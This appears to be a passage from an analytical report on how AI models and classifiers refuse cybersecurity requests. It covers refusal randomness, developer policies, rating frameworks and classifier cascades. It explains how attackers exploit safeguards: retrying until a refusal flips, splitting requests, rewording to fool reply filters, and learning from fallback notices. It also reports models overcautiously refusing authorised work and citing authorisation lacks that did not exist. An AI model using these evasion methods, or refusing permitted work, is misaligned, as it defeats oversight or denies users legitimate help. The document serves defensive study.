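A model can also give different answers to the same input. It writes one token at a time and usually picks each at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. If an early token starts a refusal, the rest of the answer tends to continue it.

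Suppose a model refuses a particular request with probability *p*. The chance that the first of two runs refuses and the second accepts is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance of at least one acceptance in *n* tries is 1 − *pⁿ*. With a 90% refusal rate and five tries, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

| Chance of refusal | Two runs disagree | At least one acceptance in five tries |
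|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 42% | 83% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% |

These figures assume that each run has the same *p* and that no run affects another. This is reasonable for fresh conversations with identical input. It fails if the user keeps asking in the same conversation, where the model can see its earlier refusal, or if the provider notices the repeated attempts and suspends the account. Such monitoring is one of the better defenses against an attacker who keeps trying.

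The same arithmetic raises the chance that defenders who run many agents will get a refusal. Cloudflare typically ran around fifty agents at once, each looking for one class of flaw. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance of refusing, at least one would refuse in about 40% of batches, and part of the code might go unchecked.

These formulas don't work with a model's average refusal rate, because *p* differs from one request to another. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as office assistants that had to decide whether to carry out requests, and in one condition sent each model the same input twice. Averaged over all models and requests, the agents carried out about 60% of the tasks, so the formula predicts disagreement in about 48% of pairs, but only 10.5% disagreed. For a given model, most requests evidently had a *p* close to 0 or 1, and only a minority could easily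 have gone either way.

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on average, an attacker who tries a randomly picked request five times has between a 10% and a 41% chance of success. The chance is 41% if every request has the same 10% chance of being accepted on each try. It stays at 10% if the model always refuses the same nine requests out of ten and always accepts the other one, because trying again then achieves nothing.

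Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got responses in more than one category (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of the prompts got mixed responses. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent grading by the model that sorted the responses.

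The clearest cases were the most stable. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fall in the same category. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and 89% of the requests for copyrighted text. This is consistent with chance mattering mainly near the boundary between refusing and complying.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not make their refusals more consistent. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the first fifth of the reasoning largely determined whether a model would refuse, and that later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that the internal refusal signal dropped sharply near the end of the reasoning in models with weak safety training, but dropped little or not at all in better-trained models.

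Chance could explain Cloudflare's case. If the model refuses with probability *p* and the change to the environment had no effect, the probability of a refusal followed by an acceptance is *p*(1 − *p*), which can be as high as 25%. Repeating the test would settle whether the change mattered. If the model refused all five times before the change and never in five tries after it, chance would be a poor explanation, because five refusals randomly spread over ten runs would all fall in the first five only once in 252 times.

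Chance is a weaker explanation for Irregular's pair, because three models gave the same pattern. If the preambles made no difference, the probability of all three doing so would be at most 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since Linder and colleagues presumably picked a striking example from a larger collection.

Faulty measurement can also make refusals look random. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. The final version withdrew the figure because the test had counted failures of Anthropic's overloaded service as refusals. Across 400 runs with four models, all presented as authorised penetration tests, no model kept refusing after one reminder that the test was authorised.

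### Models and versions

Each developer has its own policy and training examples, so models differ in which tasks they refuse. This would help explain why refusal rates varied so widely in the dummy test by Jones and colleagues. Even the strictest models refused in different ways. GPT-5.2 gave reasons, while GPT-5.1 Codex gave the same one-sentence apology every time, from which a user could not tell what to change.

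A new version of a model can refuse more or fewer harmful requests than the previous one. In image tests that Takehi and colleagues ran without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests and Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 20.8%, while Kimi's rate fell from 39.4% in version K2.5 to 30.6% in K2.6. A security team that has found wording its model accepts may therefore have to find new wording after an upgrade.

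### When the answer should change

Some of this variation is appropriate. A penetration test is legal on the user's own server but a crime on a stranger's without permission, so a model that gave both users the same answer would be wrong about one of them. Consistency alone is also a poor goal, because a model could achieve it by refusing every request.

A model should change its answer if new context gives reliable evidence about who is asking, what they are allowed to do or what harm could follow. By Cloudflare's account, the change to its project's environment gave no such evidence. Irregular's malicious preamble did, since few people falsely claim to be criminals, but its absence was almost no evidence in the user's favour.

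Siu and colleagues tested whether models change their answers for the right reasons. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios with the same request, which the model should carry out in one scenario and refuse in the other. The scenarios in each pair differed only in the user's permissions or the source of the instructions. A model passed a pair only if it got both scenarios right, so one that always refused would score zero.

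Without the information about permissions and sources, the two requests in each pair were identical, so the models could pass only by chance, and they passed 5.8% of pairs. With the information, they passed 49%. Almost all of the improvement came from unauthorised requests, which the models refused 86% of the time, up from 40%. They carried out only about 61% to 63% of authorised requests, with or without the information.

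This is good evidence that context can make refusals more accurate. But in these tests the software around the model supplied the permissions, whereas in an ordinary chat the user types them. The tests also used office tasks, such as forwarding a client list, and security requests may be harder to judge.

Siu and colleagues then examined 500 cases in which a model had failed to carry out an authorised request. In 22% of them, the model's response cited the sensitivity of the material, such as personnel data, and did not address whether the user had permission. In another 12%, the response stated that the user lacked an authorisation, although the system had not indicated this. Such statements became more common when the models were given the full list of permissions, because they misread it.

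## Written rules for which security requests to refuse

A model's refusal training and its classifiers often follow the same written policy, so one bad rule can cause errors in both. For each kind of request, the policy must specify whether the user gets full help, partial help or none, and whether that depends on who is asking.

A developer can base the decision to refuse on the request's content (the technical work the model would do), the user's intent (what they want to achieve with it) or the user's authorisation (permission from the system's owner). A user can have good intent without authorisation, or authorisation without good intent. For example, a student might probe a hospital's website without asking, hoping to report any flaws, while an administrator with permission to log in might plan to sell the customer database.

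### Rating the content of a request

An attacker who hides a bad purpose still has to describe the work, which is why Linder and colleagues base refusals on content. Their framework has five scales:

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack's work that the model would do. Its levels are none or almost none, minimal, meaningful, and full or near-full automation. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing exploits for them contributes meaningfully. Finding live targets and attacking them as well would reach the top level.
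- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if the user is an attacker. The levels are negligible, low, medium, high, and critical to catastrophic. They depend on how far the harm could spread, how easily someone could reverse it and how soon defenders would notice. Tightening a company's access permissions carries negligible risk, while delaying a hospital's switch to emergency power could kill people.
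- **Technical complexity** is the expertise that a correct answer would show. The levels are non-expert, apprentice (about one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten).
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the user's security. It can be negligible, moderate, significant or essential. Comparing network traffic with lists of known malicious addresses is a significant benefit, because it can reveal many kinds of attack.
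- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** runs from extremely rare through quite uncommon, occasional and quite common to extremely common. An antivirus scan is extremely common. Installing a certificate that lets a company inspect encrypted traffic is quite uncommon, though companies do it.

The first three scales estimate how much an answer would help an attacker, based on how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how much harm that attack would do. Even a large contribution raises that chance very little if any novice could do the task without help. The defensive benefit and frequency scales estimate what defenders would lose from a refusal. Complexity also affects that loss, since an expert-level answer is especially useful to a company with no expert on staff.

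Linder and colleagues add up the defensive value across all users but assess harm one response at a time. They reason that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so an average would hide the most harmful cases.

To build the scales, security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and labelled them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then searched for pairs of prompts that had identical labels but seemed to deserve different decisions. When they found such a pair, they redefined a scale or added one. They also dropped scales that did not help, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. The framework therefore organises these experts' judgement, and Linder and colleagues do not present it as an objective measurement.

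### From ratings to a decision

The levels allow 1,600 combinations (4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5), too many to write a separate rule for each. Linder and colleagues instead use decision trees, which check a few ratings in turn and end in an answer or a refusal. The strictest of their three example trees uses only two scales. It allows a request if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five scales.

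In one example, a user asks the model to review a company's DNS settings, which direct internet traffic and email to the right machines, and to suggest protections against forgery. The experts judged that answering would contribute nothing to an attack and bring a significant benefit, but they rated the risk as medium. Both five-scale trees allow the request, but the two-scale tree refuses it because it does not account for how little the answer would help an attacker.

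Another user wants to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses, to allow data transfers outside working hours. The experts rated the contribution as minimal, the benefit as moderate and the risk as medium, and only the most permissive tree allows the request. This result is uncomfortable because a data thief would want the same change.

Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three trees, and they acknowledge that a model following the two-scale tree would refuse many useful defensive requests. If it followed the tree literally, it would even refuse to convert a folder of images from JPG to PNG, one of their examples of negligible defensive benefit, though a developer would presumably apply the tree only to security requests. They also mark one request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused under this tree, which contradicts the stated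 rule and is probably a mistake.

### Two requests that attack taxonomies treat alike

Intruders often want their software to start again whenever a machine restarts or somebody logs in, which security people call persistence. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help with this. One user wants to run a script at every Windows login, and the other wants to load software whenever a Cisco Meraki device (cloud-managed network equipment) starts up. Both want to automate the process.

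Three standard taxonomies of attacks put these two requests in the same class. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, lists both under "Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts". Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain puts them at the installation stage, and a similar model from the security company Mandiant puts them under maintaining presence. A policy that relied on these classes alone would have to allow both requests or refuse both.

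| Scale | Windows | Cisco Meraki |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

*Expert ratings of the two requests, from Linder and colleagues.*

Explaining how to load custom software onto a Meraki device would help an attacker more than explaining how to make a program start when a user logs in to Windows, and refusing the Meraki request would inconvenience fewer legitimate users. Many ordinary programs start at Windows login, setting this up takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably catch a malicious version. Fewer people have a good reason to load their own software onto a Meraki device, the job requires an expert, and such devices are worse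 at detecting intruders.

The two requests have different ratings, but a policy may still treat them alike. The two-scale tree refuses both because neither has more than a negligible defensive benefit. The best reason to answer the Windows question is that it is everyday computer work, which the defensive benefit scale does not measure. A tree would have to use the frequency scale to allow the question.

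### Weak points of the framework

The experts mostly agreed about offensive contribution. They found frequency much more subjective, because each had worked with different technology at different companies. They also disagreed on whether extracting data from NTDS.dit, a file where Windows networks store scrambled account passwords, takes the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues recommend combining labels from several experts and estimating frequency from real data.

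They assigned every label by hand, which is impossible for a service with millions of users. A developer would need an automatic labelling system, and its mistakes would add to any in the policy. An attacker could also word a request so that the system mislabels it.

The framework rates each request in isolation, so it can miss request splitting, in which an attacker divides a job into harmless-looking parts. It also doesn't distinguish between explaining a step and carrying it out. A company might reasonably want a model to explain how to delete a server's logs without letting it log in and delete them. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction later.

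### Anthropic's four categories

The four categories that Anthropic published for Fable 5's classifiers list types of work instead of rating each request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, tampering with logs, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks, security assessments of industrial controls, finding vulnerabilities that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
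| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware analysis | Allow |

*Selected examples from Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.*

The prohibited list includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as evading defences and copying data out of a network. Anthropic bans both because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks. The ban would probably cover the request to silence a network monitor, even though the most permissive of Linder and colleagues' trees allows it.

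Most of the list describes content, but some of it also depends on authorisation. The ban on copying data out, for instance, applies to "stolen" data that leaves its owner's control. A penetration tester and a thief might run the same commands, so whether the data is stolen depends only on the owner's permission.

The policy classes malware analysis as benign, but the older models in the competition study refused about a third of such requests. Those models came from several companies and predate the policy, so their refusals don't measure Fable's error rate. They suggest that a clear written rule could help if training and classifiers followed it. Web scraping, which the models in Linder and colleagues' example refused, falls under other rules.

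### A rule that moves as other models improve

Both dual-use categories include finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts a search as high-risk only if other widely available models could not find the same flaw.

Attackers can benefit from any published flaw, because a report or a patch may contain enough information to build an exploit. Anthropic therefore blocks the automatic writing of exploits. It argues, however, that defenders gain more from vulnerability reports than attackers do, and quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. But if Fable could find flaws that no other model could, somebody who jailbroke it might gain attacks that nobody was prepared for.

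The same search can therefore move from one category to the other without any change to Fable. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. If a model had been able to find it then and no other tool could, the model's answer would have given an attacker a powerful new means of attack. The same answer would give an attacker nothing new today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

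The rule is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a developer has to keep testing its competitors' models to know what to refuse. If several developers adopted it, the least cautious would determine what all of them allowed, because anything its model could find would count as widely available. Anthropic could correctly reply that blocking the search elsewhere would achieve little by that point, but this gives no developer a reason to be more cautious than the others.

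A request also doesn't show how difficult the search will be. A user who asks for the vulnerabilities in a program uses the same words whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw like the one that went unnoticed in EDK II for 18 years. Fable 5.1's later rule, which allows searches in source code and blocks them in compiled binaries, avoids both problems. A classifier can usually tell which kind of file the user has supplied, and the rule doesn't have to change when other models improve. However, the rule no longer depends on what attackers gain, so it allows a search for a very obscure flaw as long as the source code is available.

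### Intent and fuller context

Campbell and colleagues argue that a request's content alone cannot separate defenders from attackers, since both may need to know how a piece of malware stays on a machine. They want developers to train models on their mistaken refusals and to give them more of the conversation, so that the models can infer the user's intent. OpenAI also considers context extremely helpful for telling defensive work from harmful uses of the same skills.

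The idea is plausible. Somebody who has spent an hour patching a server and then asks how the intruder kept access to it is probably a defender. But the competition data cannot show how much context would help, because each conversation contained only one question.

The main objection is that attackers can fake the context. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely through an AI system, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a warning that requests in defensive or administrative language can still serve an attack. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models distrust claims of permission partly because attackers so often pretend to be security researchers. A convincing work history takes more effort to fake than a single sentence, but a patient attacker could still do it.

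The content-based framework still takes some account of intent. Linder and colleagues are willing to infer it from what a request would do, but not from what the user says about it. They treat a request's rarity among legitimate users as only a weak sign of malice, because rare requests are often innocent.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completion, a training method that relies less on guessing the user's intent. It rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can, so a dual-use question may get a general explanation without the operational details. This probably explains some of the partial answers that the GPT-5.6 models gave in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A general explanation is of little use to a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

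Evidence of intent is more reliable when it counts against the user, as the malicious preamble did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, under which the model declines most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. OpenAI can still apply this boundary to an innocent user by mistake, and it may never flag a careful attacker.

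### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI's taxonomy, published with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, has three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that somebody could misuse. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems. OpenAI has since updated its policy, but the original categories show that two developers can classify the same work differently.

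| Task | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | Prohibited | Harmful action |
| Stealing passwords | High-risk dual use | Harmful action on others' systems |
| Scanning many public systems | Low-risk dual use | High-risk dual use |
| Analysing malware | Benign | Among the uses listed for trusted access |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about scanning because they worry about different things. Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on how difficult they are, while OpenAI pays more attention to scale. OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.6 were meant to make large-scale malicious use harder while still allowing the everyday work of securing systems. A defender who switches from one company's model to the other's may therefore face different restrictions. The entry for malware analysis means only that OpenAI named it as a reason to apply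 for trusted access, not that the company refused it to everyone else.

The two companies also began with different defaults. Anthropic set out to block all high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5. In February, OpenAI gave every logged-in user access to the high-risk capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and required identity checks only from people who used those capabilities often. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for that model, announced a plan to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, because trusted access would not suit everyone.

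By September OpenAI had moved much closer to Anthropic's approach. Astra was its first model to reach what it calls the critical level of cyber capability. Outside its trusted access programme, OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders. For simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

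### Authorisation as the deciding factor

Those requests were presumably the same in both settings, so the difference came from the user's status. OpenAI's usage rules also take permission into account, prohibiting dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond the permission granted. A well-meaning student who tests a hospital's website without asking would therefore break them.

Even so, OpenAI does not treat authorisation as sufficient for every request. Under the Daybreak Blue tier, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate set of advanced tasks. OpenAI considers this appropriate because the tier is not meant to cover them.

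A model also has to be trained to follow a policy that allows approved users more. In August, OpenAI published several models' responses to a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused even under Daybreak Red, the tier for the most advanced authorised work. Only the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to act on a user's approval, complied under the Red tier.

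Identity checks can confirm who a user is more easily than they can confirm that a target's owner has agreed to a test. A verified penetration tester can still attack the wrong company, so authorisation works best with limits on content. Linder and colleagues propose combining the two by using their framework to write a separate policy for each level of verification. The request about the Meraki device, for example, might get a refusal for an anonymous user and a full answer for a verified network engineer.

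Google may be doing something similar. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, includes Google among the companies that keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers. The existence of a tier does not show which requests Google's ordinary models should refuse, or whether Google draws the line by difficulty, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, or by scale.

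## Classifiers that screen requests and replies

Developers use classifiers to apply their written rules to every request while the user waits. A classifier scores a request or reply by how likely it is to break those rules. If the score passes a set threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for a closer check. A low threshold creates a wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic chose for Fable 5 in June 2026.

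### From separate filters to whole conversations

Fable's classifiers derive from a method that Anthropic announced in February 2025. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. It used the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden text, and trained classifiers on those examples. To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

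According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests. The accompanying paper of the same name (2025) describes an improved version with two filters, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the reply as the model wrote it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later adapted the method to cover hacking.

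When separate filters check the prompt and the reply, a user can get harmful content past the reply filter by asking the model to replace incriminating words with innocent ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt before the model answers, then checks the growing reply together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt as with the older filters. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison rests on only two successes against the new system and 13 against the old one.

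The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run, because a larger model now had to read every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so together they used about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the large one on everything.

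A cascade also makes the small classifier's false positives less disruptive, because a harmless request that it flags gets a slightly longer check instead of a block. Developers can therefore set its threshold low. However, the large classifier never checks harmful requests that the small one misses.

### Reading the model's activations

In the final version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation) instead of the text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Anthropic put the extra computation for the whole system at roughly 1%.

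The probe itself is simple. After each token, it multiplies every activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

It then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 4.6 gives about 0.99.

A single odd token could raise the score for no good reason, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training. Their labels also covered whole conversations. If somebody asks about server maintenance and then requests an attack, the maintenance questions are labelled "harmful" too, and a probe trained naively would learn to flag them. Their training method therefore gives more weight to the tokens that provide the strongest evidence of harm. This should matter a great deal in security work, where attacks and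 ordinary administration often start the same way.

Anthropic found that the probe and the text-reading classifier work better together than alone because they catch partly different things. The company also argues that attackers can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In such a case, a probe could detect the harmful request that the model failed to refuse.

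*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models. The system relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and uses a language model for the 8% of cases in between. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, never blocks on the probe's score alone.

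### How Fable 5 handles a request

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes the cybersecurity safeguards at launch. A request goes through up to five steps:

1. A probe reads the model's activations. It does this for all traffic, whatever the topic.
2. If the probe flags something suspicious, the conversation goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier.
3. The system combines that classifier's verdict with the probe's and decides whether to block.
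4. On most interfaces, a blocked request falls back to Opus 4.8.
5. The user gets a notice naming the model that took over.

The probe's verdict therefore counts twice, since it decides whether a conversation gets a closer look and then contributes to the final decision.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

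One test gave the model up to 300 turns to write an exploit for a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), after 27 turns on average. But the task openly asked for an exploit, which a careful attacker would avoid doing. The delay also matters, because a block on turn 27 stops the rest of the attack but leaves the attacker with the analysis from the first 26 turns.

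When a classifier is triggered, Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8. Developers who build Fable into their own software get a block by default, with a code for the category that triggered it, and have to set up the fallback themselves. Without the fallback, one false positive could stop a security agent halfway through a job.

Anthropic at first planned to leave out the notice for requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would have given worse help with these without telling the user. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A notice lets defenders tell a false positive from a bad answer, so they know to take the question elsewhere. It also shows attackers which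 attempts failed. Anthropic accounts for this when it tests its safeguards with an automated attacker, which learns of each block and can go back and try something else.

The fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, but Opus 4.8 is clearly the weaker model. In the test on open-source projects described earlier, it found something on 61.5% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also has restrictions. Anthropic recommends it for dual-use security work only with verified access, so an unverified penetration tester blocked by Fable may get little help from Opus.

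### Choosing the threshold

Every classifier gives some harmless requests higher scores than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to block a harmless request and how bad it is to allow a harmful one.

Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *M* be the damage from missing a harmful request and *F* the damage from blocking a harmless one. The expected damage is *pM* if the system allows the request and (1 − *p*)*F* if it blocks it, so blocking is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the system should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

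This is the best argument for a safety margin, and a fallback strengthens it by reducing *F*. But nobody can measure *M* or *F* precisely, and a classifier's scores are rarely accurate probabilities. In practice, developers run the classifier on sample traffic and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of blocks. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set theirs to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

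Anthropic also justifies the margin as a defense against weak jailbreaks. If a trick gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the user reaches material inside the margin, which is probably harmless. The attacker needs a stronger trick to reach the dangerous material beyond it. The margin protects much less against request splitting.

False positives depend on the quality of the classifier as well as its threshold. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the same language model on all three, turned every filter to its strictest setting, and sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier tests.

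| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Code reviews among them | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 |

*Blocks by the filters that read users' prompts, from Unit 42.*

Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 but caught only two more jailbreaks, so its stricter-looking filter would have given customers almost no extra protection.

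All the false positives on Platforms 1 and 2 were requests to review harmless code, including a script that drew charts. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassified ordinary code as an exploit. Platform 3 blocked a broader range of harmless requests, including 95 mathematics questions. The filters that screen replies caught at most two jailbreaks per platform, largely because the language model had often already refused.

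These results date from early 2025 and don't describe current products. The strictest settings probably also produced more false positives than most customers saw.

### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, about 98% of the blocks were false positives. The share can be just as high with a lower false positive rate if harmful requests are rarer. For example, if 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that detects 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the flagged requests would then be false positives.

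In general, suppose a share *h* of requests is harmful, and the classifier detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The proportion of alarms that are correct is then *hd*/(*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*). When *h* is tiny, this proportion depends almost entirely on *f*. In this example, raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one correct alarm, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

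| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.38% | 99 | 3,800 | 97% |
| 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

*Hypothetical results for a million requests, 100 of them harmful, with 99% detection.*

Anthropic reported the middle two rates for its 2025 and 2026 constitutional classifiers. The company describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless requests, but in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues it is the share of real traffic that the system flagged during a trial in which it blocked nobody, so it may include a few harmful requests. Both classifiers were built mainly to detect requests related to weapons, and few people's work involves anything similar. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity, because programmers constantly discuss bugs, passwords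 and network access.

A cascade improves these odds. Suppose a probe forwards 100,000 of the million requests to the larger classifier, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. About one in 1,000 of the forwarded requests is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. If the larger classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Compared with using that classifier alone, the cascade removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and misses one more harmful request. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since the harmless requests that a probe forwards are the ones most easily mistaken for attacks.

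Most alarms are false, so a single block is very weak evidence that a user is malicious. A developer that suspended accounts after one alarm would mostly suspend innocent people.

### False blocks over a whole session

Even a small false positive rate per request can be a nuisance over a working day. If each harmless request has a 0.25% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block in 20 requests is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. For an agent that makes 200 requests, it is about 39%.

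These figures assume that blocks are independent, but they cluster among certain users. Somebody who maintains a password manager may see several a day, while a novelist may never see one. Because of this clustering, fewer sessions contain a block, but those that do contain more of them. The average chance of a block in a 20-request session can't exceed 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, but the chance can be much higher for people who work in security.

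One false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session, so developers can set thresholds based on the false-alarm rate for whole sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes and other classifiers on 6,282 recorded agent sessions, divided into 116,589 chunks. To limit such interruptions, the researchers set separate thresholds for harmful requests and harmful assistance, then adjusted both so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in their calibration data raised an alarm.

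The sessions averaged about 19 chunks. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, about 17% of harmless sessions of that length would have raised an alarm. A developer that reports a 1% false positive rate should therefore specify whether the rate is per message or per session.

### Fable's false positives from June to November 2026

When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that it fell back to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't measure false positives. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, not just cybersecurity.

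The average is also a poor guide to how often security teams are blocked. If only 3% of sessions touched on the restricted subjects, Fable 5 could have blocked something in every one of them and still stayed under 5%. In the software review described earlier, Fable 5 refused to help a team check its own code.

Some complaints concerned topics far from security. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback, though Fable answered it normally a couple of days later. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who objected that the filters often blocked even medical questions. In contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, describes very few encounters with the classifiers.

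The biology blocks were largely deliberate. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing.

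After the June dispute, Anthropic made its cybersecurity filters stricter by adding the classifier that caught more routine coding. It partly reversed this in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5, a less capable model. The company kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

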